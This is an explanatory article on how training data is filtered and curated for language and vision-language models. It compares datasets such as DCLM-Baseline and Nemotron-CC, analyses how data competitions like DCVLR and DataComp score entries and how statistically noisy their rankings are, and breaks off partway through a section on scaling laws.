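The best-performing filter is also one of the simplest. FastText gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a short list of numbers, averages them over a document, and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs to the "good" class. It doesn't capture the meaning of sentences, but it is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens. Asking a language model about each document takes far more compute and gave worse results.

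To train the classifier, Li and colleagues gave it 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents. The choice of good examples made a large difference. These are results at the 7B-1x scale, with the top 10% of documents kept each time:

| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
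| Web pages popular on Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The explanations come from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask questions and readers vote on the answers. The Wikipedia, web and book mixture roughly copies the reference text that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so it was the conventional choice. Replacing it with questions and explanations raised the CORE score by 3.5 points.

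At the 7B-2x scale, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the version of the filtering model, even though the pool, architecture and number of training tokens were the same. Guessing gives 25%, so the best model was almost twice as far above chance as the worst.

A filter can have this much effect because the model is trained on only 276 billion of the 15.7 trillion available tokens, so every page of advertising that gets through replaces one that might have explained photosynthesis. The best classifier selected text containing a question and an explanation of the answer, which is probably why it helped with exam questions in particular. The CORE gain in the table suggests that it also selected more useful text in general, although many of CORE's tests also consist of questions and answers.

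Other steps in data preparation can change MMLU scores just as much. When Li and colleagues set their deduplication program to treat repeated runs of only five words as duplicates, MMLU accuracy fell from about 44% to 32.5%, while CORE fell by less than a point. A setting that strict damages good documents, for example by cutting "1 stick of butter" from a recipe because many other recipes contain it.

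Good filtering also made hand-picked sources less useful. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4 and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Filtering those sources with the same classifier first did not solve this. This result may hold only for the kinds of test in CORE, since Li and colleagues found their models weak at code and mathematics and added specialized data for both when they trained a larger model.

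That larger model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, scored 57.1%, and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% using 15 trillion tokens and more than six times the compute. These models also differ in their training recipes, so the comparison is less controlled than the contest. Within DCLM, at the 7B-2x scale, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, scored 37.3%.

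### Human judgments of text quality

To test whether a filter that agrees with careful human readers would be even better, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge if 499 random documents would be useful for training a language model. Three people read each document. Their instructions included examples such as a recipe for Chinese five-spice noodles, marked good, and a page promoting a 1980s rock radio show, marked bad.

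The researchers then measured how well each automatic filter agreed with the majority vote, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one. A value of 50% means no agreement. The filter that asks a language model about each document agreed best with the human readers, at about 82%, but a model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Models trained on the selections of several fastText filters scored over 31, although those filters agreed less with the readers. The best and worst fastText filters agreed with the readers equally well, at about 73%. The relationship between agreement and model performance was also weak on individual tests, and sometimes negative.

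Human quality judgments were of little use for choosing between filters. Li and colleagues suspect that people would build datasets with too little variety. A person reading one document at a time can't see that the dataset already has many like it. The judgments were also noisy, since two readers agreed only 71% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the sample was small, at 499 documents.

This is compatible with Ng's advice to get labellers to agree. In a factory, people decide what counts as a defect, so the label they agree on is correct by definition. The correct label for a training document depends on whether it improves a model's test scores, which people have had no practice at predicting.

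### Text datasets since DCLM

DCLM-Baseline was the best public text dataset for only a few months after its release in 2024. In December 2024, *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) described a dataset that Nvidia had built partly with DCLM's classifier. Nvidia combined it with two other classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three scores, so a document could get in if any one classifier scored it highly. A 12-billion-parameter language model then rewrote many of the documents. Poor pages became cleaner prose in the style of Wikipedia, and good ones also became summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers.

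Su and colleagues compared datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, changing only the 73% of the text that came from Common Crawl. The model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, the best part of their dataset, scored 59.0% on MMLU, against 53.4% for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline, and averaged 60.1 against 57.0 over ten tests. More than half of the gain in the average came from MMLU and a test of everyday common sense. Scores on most of the other tests changed by about a point or less.

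The Nemotron-CC paper also objected to strict filtering. DCLM-Baseline removes about 90% of the text it could have kept, and only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct once near-duplicates are removed. That is enough for DCLM's longest run, which uses 276 billion tokens. But a commercial model such as Llama 3.1 trains on 15 trillion, so it would have to repeat the same text about fifteen times, and earlier research had found diminishing returns after about four passes. The full Nemotron-CC dataset has four times as many distinct tokens as DCLM-Baseline and matches it on MMLU in the shorter run. DCLM's compute budget therefore favours a stricter filter than a company with a much larger budget would want.

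More datasets have outperformed DCLM-Baseline in 2026. *FLUX* (2026) reports an average of 51.92 over nine tests, against 50.48 for DCLM-Baseline, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. The MMLU scores are almost equal, at 32.14% and 31.98%, but *FLUX* gets about a quarter more usable text out of the same web crawl. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), an AI system designs the cleaning and filtering steps. Its dataset, Darwin-CC, beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.71 points over 18 tests, using models of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens. These comparisons leave out Nemotron-CC-HQ and use different tests, so they don't show which of the newer datasets is best.

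Progress on data has also affected research on models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares new architectures by training all 64 of its models on Nemotron-CC-HQ, so that the data stays fixed. In Nvidia's experiments with one recipe, the choice among Nemotron-CC-HQ, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu changed the ten-test average by 7 points, more than the new architecture in *Physics of Language Models* gains on the same tests.

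### DCVLR: curating data for a finished model

DCVLR, short for Data Curation for Vision-Language Reasoning, was a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Contestants assembled a small set of examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, rather than the data for a whole training run. Each example consisted of an image, a problem about it and a solution. The aim was to make a model better at answering questions such as physics problems with diagrams.

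Teams could submit at most 10,000 examples, taken from any source or generated with other models. The organizers did all the final training and testing with an undisclosed "8B-class" model, meaning one with about 8 billion parameters. Each team could enter up to three datasets and had to supply its code and a report of up to four pages on how it had made them. Contestants needed only one A100 chip to try out ideas, and students could apply for free computing time.

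The contest differed from its original plan. The abstract on NeurIPS's *DCVLR* page describes a set pool of candidates, like the filtering track in DataComp:

| | Proposal | Contest as run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Organizers' pool of 1 million image-text pairs | Any data |
| Size of dataset | 1,000 or 10,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Fixed model | Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Undisclosed during the contest |
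| Tests | VMCBench | Ten benchmarks, including VMCBench |

The teams did not have to choose from a shared pool, so a team could win by finding a better source or by having a stronger model write its examples, as well as by selecting examples better. The results are therefore better evidence about finished datasets than about methods of choosing from the same material.

The organizers announced the results at the end of October 2025. Elachqar (2025), in *DCVLR Competition Results*, reports that 59 teams had registered, with about 196 participants, and identifies the baseline model as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The leaderboard ranks eight teams by their best submission:

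| Rank | Team | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University of Hawaii at Manoa, team 3 | 46.12% | +7.28 |
| 2 | AFIE | 42.13% | +3.29 |
| 3 | AthenaRC | 41.81% | +2.98 |
| 4 | ZhuYun, PJLab | 38.84% | +0.01 |
| | *Baseline* | *38.83%* | |
| 5 | CoreData | 37.39% | −1.44 |
| 6 | Blackwell | 37.11% | −1.72 |
| 7 | MICV | 34.83% | −4.00 |
| 8 | KDDI Research | 20.52% | −18.31 |

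The winning Hawaii team received $3,000. AthenaRC won $1,000 for the most innovative method, and AFIE received an honourable mention and $250. The winning dataset was much smaller than the rules allowed. It had about 1,000 examples, most of them from a dataset that the organizers had supplied, according to the team's own paper, *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026). The team's official score is 46.12%. The University of Hawaii's news item *Grad Students win NeurIPS Vision-Language AI Challenge* gives the score as 49.1%, but that figure matches an experiment the team ran after the contest.

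Four of the eight ranked teams did worse than the baseline, the model without their data, and a fifth improved on it by only 0.01 points, or about two questions out of more than 16,000. One reason is that Qwen2.5-VL had already been trained extensively on images and text, and a few thousand further examples can weaken its existing skills, for instance by teaching it a different style of answer. DCLM, by contrast, starts with an untrained model, which almost any text improves. The ranked teams were probably a committed minority of the 59 that had registered, so their results may overstate how often a typical attempt to improve a model with fine-tuning data succeeds.

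## What a data competition's score measures

A winning score in a data competition shows that one dataset beat the other entries with one training recipe on one collection of tests. The dataset may also help other users, or it may only suit that contest's tests, model or candidate pool. The result depends on the scoring rule, because contestants limit their use of the resources it counts and use the others freely.

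### Four scoring rules

| Rule | Example | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a size cap | Roman numerals, DCVLR | Finished examples | Labour and compute spent on each example |
| Share of labels checked to reach 95% of clean accuracy | DataPerf label cleaning | Human checks | Difficulty of each check, compute for the ranking |
| Accuracy under a purchase budget | DataPerf data purchase | Money paid to sellers | Cost of finding out which seller is best |
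| Average over many test sets | DataComp, DCLM | Training compute | Compute spent on filtering, number of attempts |

A size cap rewards making each example more useful, whatever time or money that takes. In the Roman numeral contest, a numeral that a friend wrote by hand counted the same toward the 10,000-image limit as a copy that a program made in a millisecond. Shin and colleagues, who won DCVLR, compared the public descriptions of seven entries. Most of them used other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write or judge the solutions. A team that could afford such models could improve its examples without adding more.

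The label-cleaning rule is the only one of the four that counts human labour, and that labour is simulated. The organizers already have the correct labels, so every check takes the same effort and gives the right answer. Real reviewers take longer over a blurred picture and may disagree about it. The rule also ignores errors found after the model reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have if trained on clean labels, so the ranking is little help to a hospital that needs to find every error.

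Choosing data under a purchase budget is closer to a business decision, because the examples have prices. But Mazumder and colleagues gave contestants the whole evaluation set, so they could choose purchases to match it, whereas a real buyer has to guess what future cases will look like.

Averaging over many tests favors models that do well on many tasks, and the result depends on how the tests are weighted. DataComp gives each of its 38 test sets the same weight, so a point gained on handwritten digits counts as much as a point on ImageNet. Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the overall average across their models. On some individual tests, though, the correlation with ImageNet was negative, so a dataset can raise the average and still make the model worse at a particular task.

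DCVLR pools all its questions instead, which gives the longest tests the most weight. Of its 16,640 questions, 7,913 come from LiveXivTQA, a test about academic papers, and 5,929 from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, so these two tests make up 83% of the score. Shin and colleagues' entry raised accuracy on LiveXivTQA from 56.8% to 74.5%. That alone added 8.4 points to the pooled score, more than the entry's total gain of 7.6 points by their own measurement. Accuracy fell on six of the other nine tests. If all ten tests had equal weight, the score would have risen by only 1.3 points, from 24.1 to 25.4.

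### Repeated submissions

In DataPerf's purchase contest, a Columbia team used repeated submissions to search by brute force for the best single seller. It scored 76.45%, against 76.17% for Feiyang Kang's statistical matching. MLCommons said its rules did not forbid using multiple submissions this way, but called the brute-force approach impractical.

The higher-scoring approach is impractical because each submission gave the team information that a real buyer would have to pay for. Its score applies only to those particular sellers, and a company facing new ones would have to start again. Kang's method could at least be tried on new sellers, so its slightly lower score is probably the more useful result.

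Repeated submission also inflates scores even when nobody is searching for a loophole. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good datasets, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above its true level, compared with about 0.8 points for the best of three. The three-dataset limit in DCVLR reduced this effect, though the leaderboard still used each team's best score.

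Keeping the test set secret does not fully solve the problem, because every reported score reveals a little about the set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

The usual remedy comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, which splits the hidden test set in two. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. Limits on submissions also help, but contestants can get around them by registering several accounts. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that some competitors in a series of contests on learning from few images seemed to have done this, but the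 organizers couldn't prove it and took no action.

### Aiming at the tests

One DataComp entry added the training sets of some of the evaluation tasks to its own data. Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it for the small scale of the Bring Your Own Data track and describe it in *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge*. They rewrote poor captions with a vision-language model, added a public dataset of image-caption pairs, and then tried the training sets of 15 tasks. They kept eight, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, flowers and tissue samples. Most of these have only a category name as a label, so they made captions by putting a phrase such as "a traffic sign:" before the name.

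| Dataset | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8 million | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| Rewritten captions and public dataset | 8.9 million | 8.0% | 20.1% |
| With eight evaluation tasks' training sets | 9.5 million | 7.4% | 23.5% |
| With the digits repeated three times | 9.6 million | 7.2% | 24.2% |

The last two steps produced about half of the entry's gain over the baseline while lowering its ImageNet score. Repeating the digits raised accuracy on MNIST, the digit test, from 43% to 75%. That gain alone would have raised the average over the 38 tests by 0.84 points, but the average rose by only 0.7, so scores on the other 37 tests fell slightly on average.

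DataComp's rules allowed all of this, and Gadre and colleagues' own filter also used a test's training images, to select pictures similar to ImageNet's. Yokoo and colleagues argue that the additions bring variety, since tissue samples rarely appear on the web. Their argument has some support, because adding the training sets for two of the tasks slightly lowered the scores on those tasks but raised the average, which is hard to explain as training to the test. Adding the digits is harder to defend, because a user who doesn't need to read digits gains nothing from a model trained on them three times.

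Tests that contestants don't know about are the best protection. Gadre and colleagues kept three test sets secret, to be released after a year. DCVLR also held back several tests until the final scoring, including one on 3D scenes and six on university physics. These seven have only 1,798 questions, about 11% of the total, so they had little influence on the ranking. The winning entry scored 15.9% on them, while the model without that entry's data scored 16.5%. The drop is too small to mean much with so few questions, but the large gain on LiveXivTQA, which contestants knew about in advance, clearly did not carry over to these tests.

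### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can raise a score even when no one intends to cheat, because test questions and their answers circulate on the web. Gadre and colleagues removed from DataComp's pool the images that their search flagged as near copies of test images. These made up about 3% of the images they had downloaded, or roughly 500 million.

Li and colleagues chose not to clean DCLM's pool in this way so that researchers could study the effects of contamination. They supply tools for finding overlap with the test sets and ask every contestant to disclose a contamination report and avoid heavily contaminated data. They also plan to examine the highest-scoring entries.

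DataComp-LM also checked its own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, for leaked test questions. The researchers searched for pages containing a question from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at least one of its answer options. For long questions they searched only for the last sentence, which found more copies but also many false matches. They then deleted the matching text and trained a new model at the 7B-2x scale. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

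If copied questions had produced the high scores, accuracy should have fallen. But the search would miss a page that rewords a question, so the result is stronger evidence against copying than against paraphrase. The disclosure rule can also miss overlap, because it depends on contestants looking hard for overlap that benefits them.

### One model and one pool

A contestant who knows the fixed model can choose examples that correct its weaknesses. DCVLR's organizers therefore kept the final model secret, reasoning that a good way of curating data should work with several models. Contestants still had fairly few likely candidates to consider. Elachqar names three models for them to train (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Molmo and InternVL3), and the published baseline used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A contestant who guessed correctly could tune a dataset to the final model.

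DataPerf's selection tasks have a different weakness. A winning list may come from a good general method or from many hours spent on one pool. Mazumder and colleagues plan a "Closed Division" with a hidden training set, which would help distinguish the two because contestants can't hand-pick examples from data they have never seen. The label-cleaning task already works this way.

Neither safeguard replaces the other, because an algorithm that works on any pool may still select data that suits only one model, and a dataset that helps many models may come from a process that nobody can repeat.

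### How large a gap has to be

Chance affects every score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 40% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's accuracy on the larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 43%. A gap of 0.3 points between two such models would be too small to show which is more accurate.

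Second and third place in DCVLR were 0.32 points apart, at 42.13% and 41.81%. With the actual 16,640 questions, each score has a standard error of only 0.38 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.38² + 0.38²) = 0.54

which is still larger than the gap.

But both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. Some questions are hard for every model, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores without changing the difference much. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 350 and both are wrong on 550. Only model A is right on 55, and only model B is right on 45, so they score 40.5% and 39.5%. The difference depends only on the 100 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Its standard error is about 1.0 point,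 compared with 2.2 points if each model had taken a separate test of 1,000 questions.

Miller gives the general formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

If the correlation r between two teams' results on the same questions is 0.5, the standard error of the DCVLR gap falls from 0.54 to 0.38 points. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.9 for the 0.32-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The leaderboard does not include each team's answers to every question, so the actual correlation is unknown. The winner's four-point lead over second place is far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

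Paired comparisons don't fit easily into a leaderboard, because their precision depends on which two entries are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that, in general, one error bar per model can't represent every pair. Organizers could publish a table of pairwise differences instead.

These formulas may still understate the uncertainty. A model tends to get questions about the same paper or passage right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

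They also leave out the chance involved in training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting parameters, and ten only in the order of the training data. Over the last 30 saved versions of one run, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points.

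The simplest way to account for variation between training runs is to train on each dataset several times, as DataPerf does for speech, where the classifier is small and each run takes little compute. Repeated runs take far more compute in DCLM, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore the variation between them. Their rise of 0.9 points on MMLU after removing test questions from the training data may be due only to this variation. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between separate runs also varied a lot between the last saved versions of one run, so organizers can estimate the variation without training again. Averaging the scores of those last versions also reduces it.

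Shin and colleagues measured the noise in DCVLR scores by training the contest's model on random sets of 1,000 examples from one source. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point, three times the gap between second and third place. Even the baseline score, which involves no new training, differs between the official leaderboard (38.83%) and their paper (38.4%).

### What won DCVLR

After the contest, Shin and colleagues ran experiments that a leaderboard cannot provide, changing one aspect of the dataset at a time while keeping the contest's training recipe. Most of their entry came from Walton, a collection of image-and-text problems that the organizers supplied. They chose Walton because its examples resembled LiveXivTQA's, judging by the lists of numbers the Qwen model uses to represent each example.

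Qwen attempted every Walton problem 16 times, and its number of correct answers served as the measure of each problem's difficulty. This took about 200 hours on A100-class chips, and a DCVLR score doesn't include that computing time. Training then used sets of 1,000 examples at different levels of difficulty.

| Training data (1,000 examples) | Correct answers out of 16 | Score | Standard deviation | Runs |
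|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 38.4% | | |
| Easy | 15 or more | 44.0% | 2.4 | 3 |
| Hard | 3 or fewer | 47.2% | 2.3 | 3 |
| Random | any | 47.5% | 1.0 | 5 |
| Moderate threshold | 8 or fewer | 49.1% | 0.2 | 3 |

Within Walton, filtering for difficulty helped more than any other change tested. Qwen learns little from problems it already solves, and problems it almost never solves may be too hard to learn from. But filtering gained 1.6 points over a random sample, while the random sample was 9.1 points above the baseline, so most of the improvement came from choosing Walton. The random samples averaged more than the winning entry, which scored 46%. A contestant who drew 1,000 random examples from Walton would probably have won.

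Shin and colleagues stress that filtering helped on more than LiveXivTQA, since about 1.1 of the 1.6 points came from OlympiadBench. The baseline scored 13.4% there, the random sample 11.2% and the filtered set 14.4%, so the filter mostly repaired the damage done by training on random Walton examples. Shin and colleagues also compared the thresholds on the contest's own tests after all ten were public, so unlike the original entry's score, the 49.1% does not come from held-out tests.

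Larger datasets barely changed the average score. Random samples of 250, 1,000, 5,000 and 7,500 examples averaged 47.0%, 47.5%, 47.2% and 46.9%, and one run with 10,000 scored 46.7%. The standard deviation fell from 2.0 points at 250 examples to 0.3 at 7,500, so the extra examples mainly made the result more predictable. DCVLR's cap of 10,000 was ten times higher than it needed to be for this source and recipe.

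The team also tried to make the data more diverse by grouping similar examples and drawing from each group, balancing the branches of mathematics, and leaving out some topics. Some of these methods beat random selection, but none matched difficulty filtering, and combining them with filtering didn't help. On a second source, Open-R1, difficulty filtering scored 46.4%, grouping 45.3%, and filtering combined with leaving out topics 44.4%.

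Shin and colleagues took 1,000 examples from CoSyn, a synthetic collection, had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions as longer step-by-step explanations, and mixed them with the filtered Walton examples. The score also fell as the share of synthetic examples grew. They suspect that the synthetic examples differed too much from the rest in subject or style.

They also trained other models on the examples that Qwen had found difficult. Training on these instead of random examples raised the score from 18.2% to 23.3% for Molmo and from 31.4% to 32.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4, but lowered it from 31.6% to 30.7% for Google's Gemma 3. With so few runs, only the change for Molmo is clearly larger than the usual noise.

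Shin and colleagues do not claim that difficulty is the best guide to choosing data in general, or that diversity and synthetic data cannot help. They ran several of their checks only once, and their main experiments started from Walton, a source that suited the tests. They also kept the length of training and the learning rate fixed, and tuning these for 10,000 examples might have made better use of that data.

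## Whether the best dataset stays best when the model changes

A data competition finds the best dataset for one training recipe, but most people who use that dataset will train with a different recipe. Some researchers conclude that teams have to choose data and model together. On this co-design view, winning under a fixed recipe doesn't show that a dataset is the best for other recipes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue for this view from the way AI companies work. A data team typically compares datasets with small test runs and hands the winner to a model team, which then tunes the learning rate, batch size and other settings to suit it. OpenAI, for example, set GPT-3's batch size using a statistic that depends on the data. A test that trains every dataset with identical settings therefore doesn't match how the company will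 use the winner. Wang and colleagues would define the best dataset as the one with the lowest value of

min over λ of loss(D, λ)

where D is the dataset and λ stands for the training settings. In other words, tune the recipe separately for each dataset and then compare the results. Suppose datasets A and B have losses of 3.10 and 3.12 with a shared recipe, and tuning lowers them to 3.08 and 3.02. A would win the contest, but B is the better dataset to train on.

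This definition still gives one best dataset for each model size and budget. The stronger form of the co-design view is that the best dataset also changes with the size and the budget. How much that matters depends on how often the ranking of datasets changes and how much a team loses by using the old ranking.

### Evidence that the order holds

To test whether DCLM results on small models carry over to large ones, Li and colleagues compared the scores of ten datasets at the three smaller scales with their scores at the 7B-1x scale. The correlation was 0.838 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. Testing all ten datasets at the smallest scale takes 7% as many H100-hours as one run at 7B-1x.

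Li and colleagues call these rank correlations, but the numbers are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Pearson's r can be high even if neighbouring datasets swap ranks, as long as a few datasets are much better or worse than the rest. The value of 0.838 means that scores at the smallest scale explain only about 70% of the variation in scores at 7B.

They also tested whether the order depends on the recipe. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. These are the CORE scores:

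| Setting | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate × 0.1 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay × 0.1 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Weight decay × 10 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

The order is the same in every row, over a hundredfold range of learning rates. Scores also correlated highly when Li and colleagues changed the architecture, first to a slightly altered Transformer and then to Mamba, which works quite differently.

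A stable order doesn't mean that the gains add. At the 7B-1x scale, Li and colleagues trained on text with and without their fastText filter, at two learning rates. Filtering raised MMLU accuracy from 25.4% to 29.2% at the lower rate and from 25.5% to 38.3% at the higher one. They describe the two improvements as "orthogonal", but the interaction is

38.3 − 29.2 − 25.5 + 25.4 = +9.0

points on MMLU and +1.7 on CORE. Part of the MMLU figure is an artefact, because guessing gives 25% and the unfiltered models had hardly got above that. Still, a researcher who tested the higher learning rate on unfiltered text alone would have seen a gain of 0.1 points on MMLU and might have dropped it.

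*FLUX* has a smaller comparison, of three datasets at three model sizes, and the average over nine tests gives the same order each time:

| Parameters | FineWeb | DCLM | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 million | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 48.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| 3 billion | 48.8 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

The winning dataset's creators ran this comparison, and the individual results are less consistent than the averages. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, DCLM beats FLUX at 530 million parameters but loses at 3 billion. Both datasets also score lower at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, although the larger models trained on three times as many tokens. Something other than data quality moved these scores by about a point, which is roughly the gap between FLUX and DCLM.

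Fine-tuning provides similar evidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, searched for the best sequence of filtering steps to apply to a pool of 90,000 instructions with answers. They judged each sequence by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting subset. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven of these subsets, and the rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.82.

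The comparison covers only seven subsets, and two of them did very poorly at both model sizes, which makes the agreement look stronger. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.6. The top two subsets swapped places, but this hardly matters because they scored 51.92 and 51.90 at 7B. The third-ranked subset fell to fifth, 2.7 points behind the leader.

The same study also has evidence against stable rankings. Wu and colleagues tried several single filters on three base models, and the best choice was different for each. On Qwen2.5-3B it was a filter that picks examples relevant to the tests, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B that filter did slightly worse than random selection. On Llama3.2-1B, random selection beat all the single filters. Changing the model had a similar effect on one team's entry in the 2018 translation contest.

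### When training repeats the data

Which dataset is best can change even when the model stays the same, if training continues longer. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained DataComp's small CLIP model on either the whole of DataComp's medium pool, which has 128 million image-caption pairs, or the 10% of those pairs that pass LAION's filter. At DataComp's training budget of 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5 points more accurate on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave the better model.

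By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. A pair teaches less each time the model sees it again. Goyal and colleagues model the error as

error = a × n^b + d

where n is the number of examples seen and b is a negative exponent, so a larger size of b means faster learning. They assume that this size shrinks with repetition:

size of b on pass k + 1 = (size of b on pass 1) × (1/2)^(k/τ)

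Here τ is a half-life, measured in passes. T-MARS, a filter that covers up any text in a picture before checking whether the picture matches its caption, ranked the pool by quality. For the best tenth of the pool, b had a size of 0.18 and a half-life of 4.36 passes. For the fourth-best tenth, the size was 0.10. By the fifth pass, the value for the best tenth has fallen to 0.18 × (1/2)^(4/4.36) ≈ 0.095, so the model would learn more from a first pass over the fourth-best tenth.

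The right amount of filtering therefore depends on the training budget. According to Goyal and colleagues' curves, keeping the top 10% is best up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% after that. They calculated the curves for these combined sets from the separate tenths, without training on the combinations, and test runs agreed well with the predictions.

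In an invented example, a filtered pool has 10 million items, each worth 1 unit of learning the first time the model sees it, ½ the second time, ¼ the third, and so on. An unfiltered pool has 100 million items worth 0.3 units each on average. The budget is the total number of items the model sees, and the table shows units learned, in millions.

| Budget | Passes over the filtered pool | Filtered pool | Unfiltered pool |
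|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 40 million | 4 | 18.75 | 12 |
| 80 million | 8 | 19.9 | 24 |
| 100 million | 10 | 19.98 | 30 |

The filtered pool wins at a training budget of 40 million but loses at 80 million, with the crossover at about 66 million. It yields at most 20 million units at any budget. A contest with a budget of 40 million would correctly pick the filtered pool, but the other pool would be better for anyone who trains twice as long.

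A mixture of the two pools does better than either alone. If the filtered items are part of the unfiltered pool, the other 90 million are worth (30 − 10)/90 = 0.22 each. A third pass over the filtered items is worth 0.25 per item and a fourth is worth 0.125, so the best plan is three passes over the filtered items and then as many of the others as the budget allows. This gives 19.7 million units at a budget of 40 million and 28.6 million at 80 million. DataComp's rules would allow this. But filtered items make up three-quarters of the first mixture and three-eighths of the second, so the contestant has to know the budget in advance to choose the right mixture.

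The crossing at 450 million examples may not apply to much larger pools. CLIP learns from comparisons between pairs, and a pool ten times as large offers about a hundred times as many comparisons, so Goyal and colleagues expect that repetition could take longer to do harm. Language-model developers also repeat their data much less, usually a few times at most. But they run into the same problem when a filter is very strict, which was Su and colleagues' objection to using DCLM-Baseline for commercial training runs.

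### Curation and scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for predicting a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied how curation changes this common version:

loss = A / D^a + B / N^b + E

D is again the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. The first term is the loss due to limited data, and the second is the loss due to a limited model. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The coefficients A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as D and N grow.

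Two datasets that differ only in the coefficient A keep their order at every size, because their data terms stay in the same proportion. If the exponents differ too, the curves can cross. According to Ardalani and colleagues, earlier work had found that changing the architecture mainly shifts the coefficients. They wanted to know whether changing the data does the same.

They built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite text as clearer prose, questions with answers, or textbook chapters. They trained more than 2,000 models on these datasets, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and 100 million to 200 billion training tokens, and fitted the formula to each dataset.

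Curation changed both the coefficients and the exponents, and the changes tended to work against each other. Datasets with a larger exponent, which helps, usually also had a larger coefficient, which hurts. In two of their datasets, for example, the data terms were:

| Filtering | Coefficient A | Exponent a | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (a perplexity filter) | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
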